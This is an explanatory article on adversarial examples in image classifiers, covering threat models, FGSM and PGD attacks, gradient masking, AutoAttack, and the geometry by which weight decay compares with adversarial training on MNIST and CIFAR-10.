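# Weight decay, network size and robustness to adversarial attacks without adversarial training

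## What does it mean for a classifier to keep its accuracy under attack?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a handwritten digit "3" or a small photograph "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes these weights on labelled pictures. The resulting networks make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make many of them misclassify almost every picture by changing each pixel by a barely visible amount, in a pattern computed to cause errors. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that it still classifies such pictures correctly.

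By early 2018, the standard advice for building a robust network was to make it large and train it on images attacked with the strongest method available. This advice came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats it and adds that training on strongly attacked images is useless for low-capacity models.

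In February 2018, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa argued nearly the reverse in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. They claimed that small networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on the size of their weights, keep a high percentage of their accuracy under attack, and that surplus capacity is "actually a liability in terms of robustness". Later that year, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor compared weight decay with training on attacked images in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. The claim about weight decay was surprising partly because the method adds so little computation, and partly because other researchers had examined it years before and dropped it. Weight decay adds one term to the training objective, whereas training on attacked images slows training by a factor of roughly the number of steps in the attack.

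The February claim is about the percentage of its original accuracy that a network keeps under attack, not the accuracy it has left. Much of the disagreement comes from that difference. The evidence also did not isolate the effect of weight decay, because Galloway and colleagues had trained their small colour-image network on attacked pictures too.

### The rules of an attack

Most of the early evidence comes from two image datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10 contains photographs from ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

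A network gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial examples for an image x that the network correctly classifies as class c. An adversarial example is an image z that the network assigns to a class other than c, that is at most a distance ε (the perturbation size) from x, and that is valid, with every pixel inside the permitted range.

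The distance and the limit ε are part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, puts a precise threat model near the top, because a robustness figure without one has no definite meaning. Three distances are common:

- An L∞ attack limits the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 on the 0–255 scale, which some papers write as 8/255 or 0.031.
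- An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 gives a length of 8 × √3,072, about 443.
- An L0 attack limits how many values change, and lets each of them change as much as the attacker likes.

The usual L∞ limit on MNIST is far larger, 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, or about 77 out of 255. The digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after a change of that size.

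Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute how its output responds to every pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and hopes they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs and searches for an adversarial example by submitting many altered images.

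### FGSM and PGD

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on image x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

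x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the average weight has magnitude 0.01, pixels are on a 0–1 scale and ε = 8/255, changing one pixel by ε moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 pixels in the worst direction moves it by nearly 1. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this accumulation was the main cause of adversarial examples, but Tanay and Griffin (2018) reject that explanation in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. Whatever the cause, the attack at ε = 0.25 on MNIST raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%.

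FGSM trusts one gradient for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8, starting each attack from a random point within the limit.

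Under those settings, the attack can change a pixel with an original value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient there is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel raises the loss, the step adds 2. The new value, 127, is inside the limit, so the projection doesn't change it. If the gradient is positive again, the next step raises the value to 129 and the projection lowers it to 128. A pixel that began at 252 would stop at 255, the maximum pixel value. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, which is why the gradient at a given pixel can change sign between steps.

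### Three training objectives

Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss on unaltered images as small as possible:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E is the average over the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each image by the worst version that the threat model permits:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it for each batch of images, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and gave equal weight to the loss on clean and attacked images. Mądry and colleagues dropped the loss on clean images, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Examples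 in Modern Machine Learning*.

Weight decay leaves the images alone and charges for the weights:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ‖w‖₂

The second term is the Euclidean length of the weights (many programs use its square), and the coefficient λ sets how heavily that term counts. An L1 version adds up the absolute values instead. With λ near zero, the weights can grow as long as this improves the fit to the training data. With a large λ, training will leave some training images misclassified if fitting them would need large weights.

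The objective in adversarial training specifies a particular attack, including the distance and the value of ε. Weight decay doesn't specify one, which is why people hoped it might help against attacks nobody had planned for. The two are easy to combine by averaging the maximum loss for each image and adding the weight penalty to that average. Several of the networks in the 2018 papers were trained this way, so a network trained with weight decay may also have been trained on attacked images.

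### Capacity

A network's capacity is, loosely, how complicated a function it can fit. The simplest measure of capacity is the number of parameters, which are the weights plus a few other adjustable constants. Capacity also depends on width, the number of units or filters in a layer, and depth, the number of layers. Mądry and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network by making its layers ten times wider. The large network in the 2018 comparisons has 32 layers, while the small network that Galloway, Tanay and Taylor called CNN-L2 has four.

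CNN-L2 has 184,800 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the field but still more than three times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. A parameter count alone therefore does not show that a network is too small to memorise its data. Citing theoretical work by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, Galloway and colleagues argued that limiting the weight norm can also restrict what a shallow network fits, however many weights it has. A network can thus be "small" in the number of its weights or in their size, and if an experiment changes both at once, we cannot determine which made the network robust.

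### Accuracy left and accuracy kept

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and size. An image the model already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. Properly measured robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy. The retained share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

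Robust accuracy and retained share can rank models in opposite orders. The figures below are invented, for a test with ten equally common classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Small network | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Answers "frog" to everything | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The small network keeps a much larger share of its accuracy under attack, but the large one still classifies more pictures correctly. The third model is useless, but it loses no accuracy because no change to a picture alters its answer. Some of the very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up like this, giving every image the same class.

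Retained shares are also hard to compare because they are calculated over different images. The 50% that the small network classifies correctly are probably the easier images, those well inside their class. The large network's 90% includes many hard ones, which one would expect to be misclassified first under attack. Part of the small network's advantage may therefore come from having misclassified the fragile images even before the attack.

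The measure is still useful because it separates the damage done by the attack from the damage done by a poor fit. Galloway and colleagues needed that separation for their proposal, which was to start with a small network, check that whatever accuracy it has survives attack, and then add capacity step by step until the accuracy is good enough. This approach works only if the share of accuracy kept under attack stays high as the network grows, and a high share in a small network doesn't show that it will.

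### How a weak attack flatters a model

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images where that one failed. For example, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a 0–1 scale, testing with FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get 70% of those right.

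When an attack fails on a model that isn't robust, the most common reason is gradient masking, where the gradients are uninformative and an attack that follows them misses nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. Large scores are enough to cause it. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, since the highest score is still the highest, but it raises the network's stated confidence to almost exactly 1. The usual loss is then flat, the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found something close to this in a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD-type attack on the usual loss, a retained share of 98%, but fell to 40.22% under a fuller set of attacks, a retained share of 49%.

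Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how widespread the problem was. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They also listed symptoms. It is suspicious if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attacker without the weights does better than one with them, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or if a larger ε brings no more success. With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed on every image. (The constant answer "frog" is the one honest exception.)

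AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, turned these lessons into a fixed test with nothing for the evaluator to tune. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it:

- The first is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls.
- The second is the same procedure with a different loss, which divides the gap between the true class's score and a rival's by a measure of the spread of the top scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 then makes no difference.
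- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, is a query attack that makes random changes and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One model's accuracy fell from 89.48% under the first attack to zero under the second. The large network of Mądry and colleagues scored only three points below its published figure. AutoAttack soon became the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that reports AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models.

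The two papers by Galloway and his co-authors came out two years before this test, and their figures come mostly from FGSM, PGD and a few attacks of other kinds. There are two reasons to give these figures some trust, though neither replaces testing with a stronger attack. First, weight decay shrinks a network's scores, so it should make the masking that comes from very large scores less likely. Second, in the comparison with adversarial training, Galloway and his colleagues raised the perturbation size until accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which is one of the recommended checks.

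### Why weight decay had been set aside

The early case against weight decay comes mainly from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had both an argument and an experiment. The argument starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes with labels y = +1 and −1. There the worst L∞ attack lowers the quantity y(w·x + b), which measures how firmly the classifier is right, by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss for adversarial training and the loss for L1 weight decay then look much alike:

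adversarial training: log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

L1 weight decay: log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training and L1 weight decay both penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values, but adversarial training applies the penalty inside the loss, while weight decay adds it outside. The penalty inside the loss has little effect when the classifier is right by a wide margin, because the loss is then near zero, but weight decay's penalty remains however good the classifier is. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attack can do. They expected the overestimate to be worse with more than two classes, because one change to an image cannot usually do the greatest possible damage to every class score at once, and worse again in deep networks.

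In one experiment, L1 weight decay was applied to the first layer of a maxout network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training had worked well on the same task with ε = 0.25. A weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than that ε, was still too large, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network train normally but gave no benefit.

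Another argument against weight decay was that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. People usually think of overfitting as random, so two networks should overfit differently. If they share errors, overfitting seems to be the wrong explanation, and weight decay, which is meant to reduce overfitting, seems to be the wrong defence. Galloway and colleagues answered that oversized networks trained on the same pictures by the same procedure may well overfit in the same way. Papernot and co-authors later narrowed the choice of defences further by asking for ones that did not seriously harm accuracy on clean images, as strong weight decay often does. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor thought that this harm should be weighed against the gain, and that it was no reason to exclude a method beforehand.

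They also re-examined the maxout experiment and found little evidence in it. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported one number from one trial, an error rate on training images, and no measurement under attack. They had not reported the network's architecture, depth or training time, and it was unclear whether they had applied weight decay alone or with adversarial training. They also had not reported trying weight decay on the logistic regression model that their argument was about.

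## How can weight decay make a classifier harder to fool?

A two-class linear classifier computes a score, s(x) = w·x + b, and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Multiplying w and b by 0.1 changes neither its answers nor the smallest perturbation that would change each one, so it is not obvious why smaller weights should help against an attacker.

In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin showed that the size of the weights during training determines which training images most influence a linear classifier, and therefore which way its boundary faces. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor then used the same geometry to compare weight decay with adversarial training.

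### How the size of the weights changes the loss

The images with a score of exactly zero form the classifier's boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Let d(x) be the Euclidean distance from image x to this boundary, with a minus sign on the side where scores are negative. Then

s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x)

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With labels y = +1 and −1, the product y d(x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. For those images it is also the length of the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary. Logistic regression minimises the average over the training images of

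f(‖w‖ · y d(x)), where f(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z))

The length ‖w‖ therefore acts as a scale on the loss. Here is the loss for three invented images, once with large weights and once with small ones:

| Signed distance y d(x) | Loss with ‖w‖ = 10 | Loss with ‖w‖ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (right, far from the boundary) | 0.000000002 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 (right, close to the boundary) | 0.007 | 0.668 |
| −0.5 (wrong) | 5.007 | 0.718 |

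With large weights, nearly all the loss comes from the misclassified image. Moving the boundary further from the other two would barely reduce the loss, so training puts the boundary where it reduces the mistakes. As ‖w‖ grows, minimising the loss becomes the same as minimising the average distance by which images lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

When the weights are small, the curve f is nearly straight over the whole range of scores, and the loss is approximately ln 2 − ½‖w‖ y d(x). Moving any image one unit further towards its correct side then lowers its loss by the same amount, about 0.05, whether or not the classifier already had it right. Training therefore maximises the average of y d(x) over all the training images. Tanay and Griffin call this average the adversarial distance, d_adv. The same happens with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), used by support vector machines (SVMs,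 another standard kind of linear classifier).

The weight-decay coefficient λ determines where training falls between these extremes. When λ is small, mainly the misclassified images influence training, whereas every image does when λ is large.

### The tilt of the boundary

The adversarial distance has a simple geometric form. Suppose that the training set contains equally many images of class I (label −1) and class J (label +1), and that the average images of the two classes are i and j. Write ŵ for the weight vector scaled to length 1, and b′ for b/‖w‖. The average of y d(x) over class J is ŵ·j + b′, and over class I it is −ŵ·i − b′. Averaging the two removes b′:

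d_adv = ½ ŵ·(j − i) = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

Here θ is the tilting angle, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class means. If the means are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 at θ = 0°, 2.5 at 60° and 0.44 at 85°. The classifier with θ = 0° and a boundary halfway between the means is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. Strong weight decay pushes a linear classifier towards θ = 0°.

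Training might produce a boundary tilted by 85° because a large tilt can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that image data vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Rotating the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the flat direction changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the images, so clean accuracy would hardly change, but the average distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

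Tilting the boundary can also slightly improve the fit to the training set. In a two-dimensional example, Tanay and Griffin added one noisy point to two well-separated clusters. Without weight decay, the boundary tilts to classify that point correctly and ends up close to all the other points. With enough weight decay, the boundary doesn't tilt and the noisy point stays misclassified.

They had tried a larger version in the 2016 paper, with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that any classifier's expected error was at least 2.5%. An SVM with regularisation (a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay) had a training error of 2.2% and a tilt of about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the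 pure noise, and its tilt was about 87°. Barely visible, noise-like changes could then flip its answers, even though an unregularised SVM maximises the distance from the boundary to the *nearest* training image. Keeping that smallest distance positive for the pure-noise images as well meant losing most of the average distance.

Stopping short of a perfect fit can make a classifier more robust even when the training data has no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) examined high-dimensional linear classifiers trained on such data. Adding an L2 penalty or stopping training early gave lower error on both clean and attacked data than training until the classifier fit the data perfectly with the widest margin.

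The tilting account competes with the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, that many tiny pixel changes add up in high dimensions. Tanay and Griffin objected that the classifier's score is also a sum over those pixels, so the change need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions, and trained an SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took an L2 perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or roughly 0.16 per pixel on a 0–1 scale in both cases. The classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions. But enlarging a picture adds few new directions of variation, so the test is weaker evidence about images with more real detail.

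### Varying the strength of weight decay

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at their original size, using seven levels of regularisation. The tilt was about 4° at the strongest level, where the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and about 83° at the weakest, where they looked like random noise. The middle level gave the lowest test error. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, so the extra tilt at those levels reduced both robustness and accuracy.

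Their 2018 article extended the experiment to every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 million. As before, training error was lowest at small λ, adversarial distance was greatest at large λ, and test error was lowest in between. Pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, led to stronger tilting than easy pairs such as 0s and 1s.

Some adversarial examples therefore come from tilt that improves accuracy, and others from tilt beyond the point of lowest error. Weight decay can remove the second kind without reducing accuracy, but removing more tilt than that makes the classifier less accurate. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor believed that most adversarial examples seen in practice are of the second kind, which is due to overfitting. If so, robustness should require little loss of accuracy. The linear experiments support this only up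 to the λ with the lowest test error, where the boundary still has some tilt.

Very strong weight decay produces a poor classifier. The offset b drops out of d_adv, so maximising the average distance sets the direction of the boundary but not its position. For 1s against 8s at the largest λ, the boundary was in the wrong place and both training and test errors were very high.

The benefit also depends on how the images are preprocessed. Tanay and Griffin tried two common methods: rescaling each pixel separately, and PCA whitening, which rescales the data to give every direction the same variance. They chose the amount of regularisation that gave the best accuracy, and test error fell to 1.2% and 1.5% respectively. But the tilt, measured in the original pixels, was about 86° with per-pixel rescaling and almost exactly 90° with whitening, where perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the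 answer. Rescaling magnifies directions in which the images hardly vary, so a small weight on the rescaled data can correspond to an enormous weight on the original pixels. An L2 penalty on the new weights then does little to prevent tilting.

### An average distance is not robust accuracy

Robust accuracy depends on how many images lie on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε from it, which the average distance does not determine. If half the images are 9.9 from the boundary and the other half are 0.1 from it, the average is 5, but a perturbation of 0.2 fools the classifier on the closer half.

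The nearest centroid classifier has the largest possible d_adv, but it can still be less robust than a tilted classifier. Suppose the distances y d(x) are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The share of images still classified correctly after an L2 attack of size ε is then Φ((d_adv − ε)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose the class means are 10 apart, and σ is 4 for the nearest centroid classifier but 1 for a classifier tilted by 60°, because the images vary less in that direction.

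| L2 perturbation size | Accuracy at θ = 0° | Accuracy at θ = 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 93% |
| 2 | 77% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |

The tilted classifier has half the average distance of the untilted one, yet it is more accurate on clean images and against an attack of size 1. The untilted classifier is more accurate only when ε exceeds about 1.7. So even for a linear classifier, whether stronger weight decay improves robust accuracy can depend on the size of the attack.

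### Adversarial training moves the images

Weight decay changes the scale of the loss, and adversarial training shifts the images within it. Galloway and colleagues derived this for an L2 attacker, who does most damage by moving each image a distance ε straight towards the boundary, to x′ = x − εyŵ. Substituting this into the score gives

y(w·x′ + b) = ‖w‖ (y d(x) − ε)

Under an attack of size 0.5, an image at distance 2 from the decision boundary has the same loss as an unattacked image at distance 1.5. The attack moves images that were safely correct into the part of the loss curve where they affect training, which widens the margin.

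An L∞ attacker instead changes each pixel by ε in the direction that hurts, giving x′ = x − εy sign(w). Since w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁, this substitution produces the penalty ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss. (The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed in 2014 leaves the label out of the attack, and for one of the two classes it makes the images easier.)

Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in having the penalty inside the loss, because it fades once the classifier is confidently right. Galloway and colleagues replied that this happens only when ε is small. With a larger ε, many shifted images land on the wrong side, where the loss is nearly a straight line and the penalty acts at full strength, as it does in weight decay. They argued that the weights then keep shrinking while the training loss rises. By the time the loss starts to curve again, few weights are still above zero, and training changes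 those few abruptly. They also thought that training might push the classifier towards wrong answers, since these keep the penalty active. They argued that weight decay has no such unstable range because it doesn't shift the images.

The claim that a large ε ruins training is right, but it can be proved more simply. Since f is convex, the average loss under attack is at least f(‖w‖(d_adv − ε)). If ε is greater than d_adv, this exceeds ln 2, the loss of a classifier whose weights are all zero. Whatever the direction of the weights, d_adv is at most ½‖j − i‖. So if the means are 10 apart and an L2 attack has size 6, no weights give a lower loss than zero weights, and a classifier that preferred wrong answers would have a higher loss. For an L∞ attack, the corresponding limit is half the largest difference between the two average images at any single pixel, which cannot exceed 0.5 on a 0–1 scale.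 Galloway and colleagues found that training on 3s and 7s worked at ε = 0.25 and failed at 0.5.

Very strong weight decay also shrinks the weights towards zero. With the squared penalty λ‖w‖², the weights never reach zero and still point roughly along the line between the class means, which makes this form more forgiving than adversarial training. With the unsquared penalty λ‖w‖, which appears in Galloway and colleagues' derivation, the weights do reach zero once λ exceeds a quarter of the distance between the means.

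Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training an SVM with a penalty on the weights is equivalent to training it against worst-case changes to the data. In this sense, weight decay is itself a defence against an attacker. The attacker in their theorem has one budget for the whole training set and can divide it among the images in any way, whereas in adversarial training each image has its own budget of ε. The shared budget explains why the weight decay penalty never disappears. When the classes overlap, as the theorem requires, at least one image is always on the wrong side of the decision boundary. An attacker can use the entire budget c on that image and raise the hinge loss by c‖w‖, however safe all the other images are.

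Work on linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, shows when adversarial training and weight decay give different results. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) reports that adversarial training can be equivalent to a weight penalty when there are more data points than parameters, given a suitable ε and symmetrically distributed inputs. With more parameters than data points and an ε below some threshold, adversarial training returns the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly, whereas weight decay with any positive λ would leave some error. If fitting noise tilts the boundary, adversarial training with a small ε does not prevent this in such a model.

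### Each penalty suits a different attack

The norm used in weight decay affects which attacks it protects against most, even though its objective doesn't include an attack. An L∞ attack of size ε can change a linear score by up to ε‖w‖₁, and an L2 attack by up to ε‖w‖₂. An L1 attack has a fixed total change to divide among the pixels. The most effective one puts all of it on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, which changes the score by the total times that weight. The matching penalties are the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ attacks, their Euclidean length for L2 attacks and the largest absolute weight for L1 attacks.

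An L1 penalty drives many weights to zero, which helps when the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that L∞ adversarial training in regression also gives sparse weights and is similar to the Lasso, the standard method with an L1 penalty. But sparse weights make a classifier easier to fool for an attacker who can alter a few pixels a lot, because only a few pixels decide the answer. A penalty on the largest weight spreads the weights evenly, so such an attacker has to change more of the input.

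Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on spam and on malware hidden in PDF files. In the spam test, the attacker could add or remove a limited number of words. In the PDF test, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them might break the file. As the number of changes grew, SVMs with a penalty on the largest weight lost performance most slowly. The L2 penalty is a compromise, in that it never produces the best defence against an L∞ attack or against changes to a few pixels, but it does not concentrate the weights as an L1 penalty does.

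### Threes against sevens

Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on logistic regression trained to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, the same task Goodfellow and colleagues used for their linear argument. They attacked the classifier using FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier, so a weak attack cannot have inflated these results.

Several runs began from "expert initialisation", which sets the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, the direction of the nearest centroid classifier.

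| Classifier | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2014 baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of average digits, as initialised | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same start, then L2 decay with λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay with λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 decay with λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay with λ = 32 | not reported | 25% |
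| FGSM training with ε = 0.25 | about 4% | 29% |

In the third row, the headline result, FGSM error fell by 40 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Nearly all of the gain in robustness came before training began, since the starting weights, the difference between the average digits, already gave an FGSM error of about 60%. The randomly initialised run with L2 decay is better evidence for the method because it reached 64% without those starting weights. One would expect this if weight decay turns the boundary towards the nearest centroid direction.

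An error of 59% is still very high for a problem with two classes. At this perturbation size, the classifier with L2 decay was right 41% of the time, while a program that answered "7" to every image would be right about half the time under any attack. The classifier's retained share was 43%, far above the baseline's 1%. Galloway and colleagues acknowledged that 59% might seem unreasonably high, but they considered a single figure uninformative and preferred to look at how gradually accuracy falls as the attack grows. They also showed attacked images in which the average 3 was visible over a 7, or the reverse, and judged them ambiguous even to people.

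FGSM training did much better on this test, with 71% accuracy under attack and about 96% on clean images. Given enough steps, it always converged to the same solution, whatever the starting weights and with or without L2 decay at λ = 0.05. This is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' advice to use large networks, because a linear classifier has very little capacity and the attack was as strong as an L∞ attack can be.

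Galloway and colleagues nevertheless thought the FGSM-trained classifier was a bad one, because its weights did not look like a sensible template for telling 3s from 7s. To expose the problem, they designed a simple L0 attack that sets the pixels with the largest and smallest weights to white. With about 20 of the 784 pixels changed, the FGSM-trained classifier did no better than chance. An undefended classifier withstood this attack but not FGSM, and the one with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both.

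This failure follows from the way penalties match attacks. FGSM training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which concentrates the weights on a few pixels and leaves the classifier vulnerable to an attacker who can change those pixels completely. L1 weight decay should have the same weakness. Galloway and colleagues were suspicious of their L1 model with 25% error, even though it resisted FGSM attacks better than the FGSM-trained model, and they preferred L2 decay. The L0 comparison probably favoured L2 decay slightly, because they took the pixel positions from classifiers trained with FGSM or L1 decay. An attacker who chose pixels using the L2 classifier's weights might have done more damage to it.

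*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* describes a related experiment on the same digits with a smaller perturbation, ε = 0.1. Galloway and colleagues varied the precision of the weights, the number of bits that store each one. Every classifier they trained had L2 decay with a coefficient of 0.05, and all but the 1-bit one below started from the difference between the average digits.

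| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of average digits, untrained | 94.8% | 80.1% | 84% |
| 32-bit weights | 95.0% | 81.1% | 85% |
| 32-bit weights, adversarial training | 96.7% | 82.3% | 85% |
| 8-bit weights | 95.8% | 84.8% | 89% |
| 5-bit weights | 95.8% | 82.8% | 86% |
| 3-bit weights | 95.8% | 73.8% | 77% |
| 3-bit weights, adversarial training | 97.0% | 18.8% | 19% |
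| 2-bit weights | 94.7% | 52.2% | 55% |
| 1-bit weights, random start | 96.7% | 34.0% | 35% |

At this smaller ε the classifiers are useful under attack, and the untrained one is almost as robust as any of the others. Training for 50,000 steps with full precision improved robustness by one percentage point. The most accurate classifier on clean images was also the easiest to fool, and Galloway and colleagues recommended accepting about 5% error on clean images for this problem. They concluded that adversarial training can do harm, though it did so with 3-bit weights and not with 32-bit ones. We cannot tell from this experiment how much weight decay contributed, because every trained classifier used it.

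### From a flat boundary to a network

A network's boundary is curved, so no single tilting angle describes it. Many networks are nevertheless made of linear pieces. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and near any given image a ReLU network behaves like one linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin used this to write the score of a two-class network as

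s(x) = ‖∇ₓs‖ d(x)

where ∇ₓs is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and d(x) is now an estimate of the distance to the boundary, based on the linear piece around x. The gradient's length has taken the place of ‖w‖ as the scale of the loss, but it differs from image to image. Weight decay can only reduce it indirectly, by shrinking the weights of all the layers.

Galloway and colleagues worked out how scaling the weights changes the outputs of ReLU networks that have no biases (the added constants, like b in the linear case) and no batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values inside the network. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Scaling the weights of all L layers by c therefore multiplies the network's scores by c^L. In a four-layer network, halving every weight divides the scores by 16.

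Networks with several classes usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k a probability proportional to e^(s_k/t). The temperature t is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Multiplying the scores by c^L has the same effect as setting t to 1/c^L. Suppose a four-layer network gives the right class a score of 4 and the only other class a score of 0. The right class gets a probability of 98%, and the loss is 0.018. Halving all the weights reduces the score of 4 to 0.25, which lowers the probability to 56% and raises the loss to 0.576. The network still gives the same answer, but an image that contributed almost nothing to training now contributes much more.

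Adversarial training also raises the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly, so both methods give these images more influence on training. They differ in how they spread the extra loss. To a first approximation, an L2 attack of size ε lowers the probability of the right class by ε times the length of that probability's gradient, so adversarial training adds the most loss where a small change to the image has the greatest effect.

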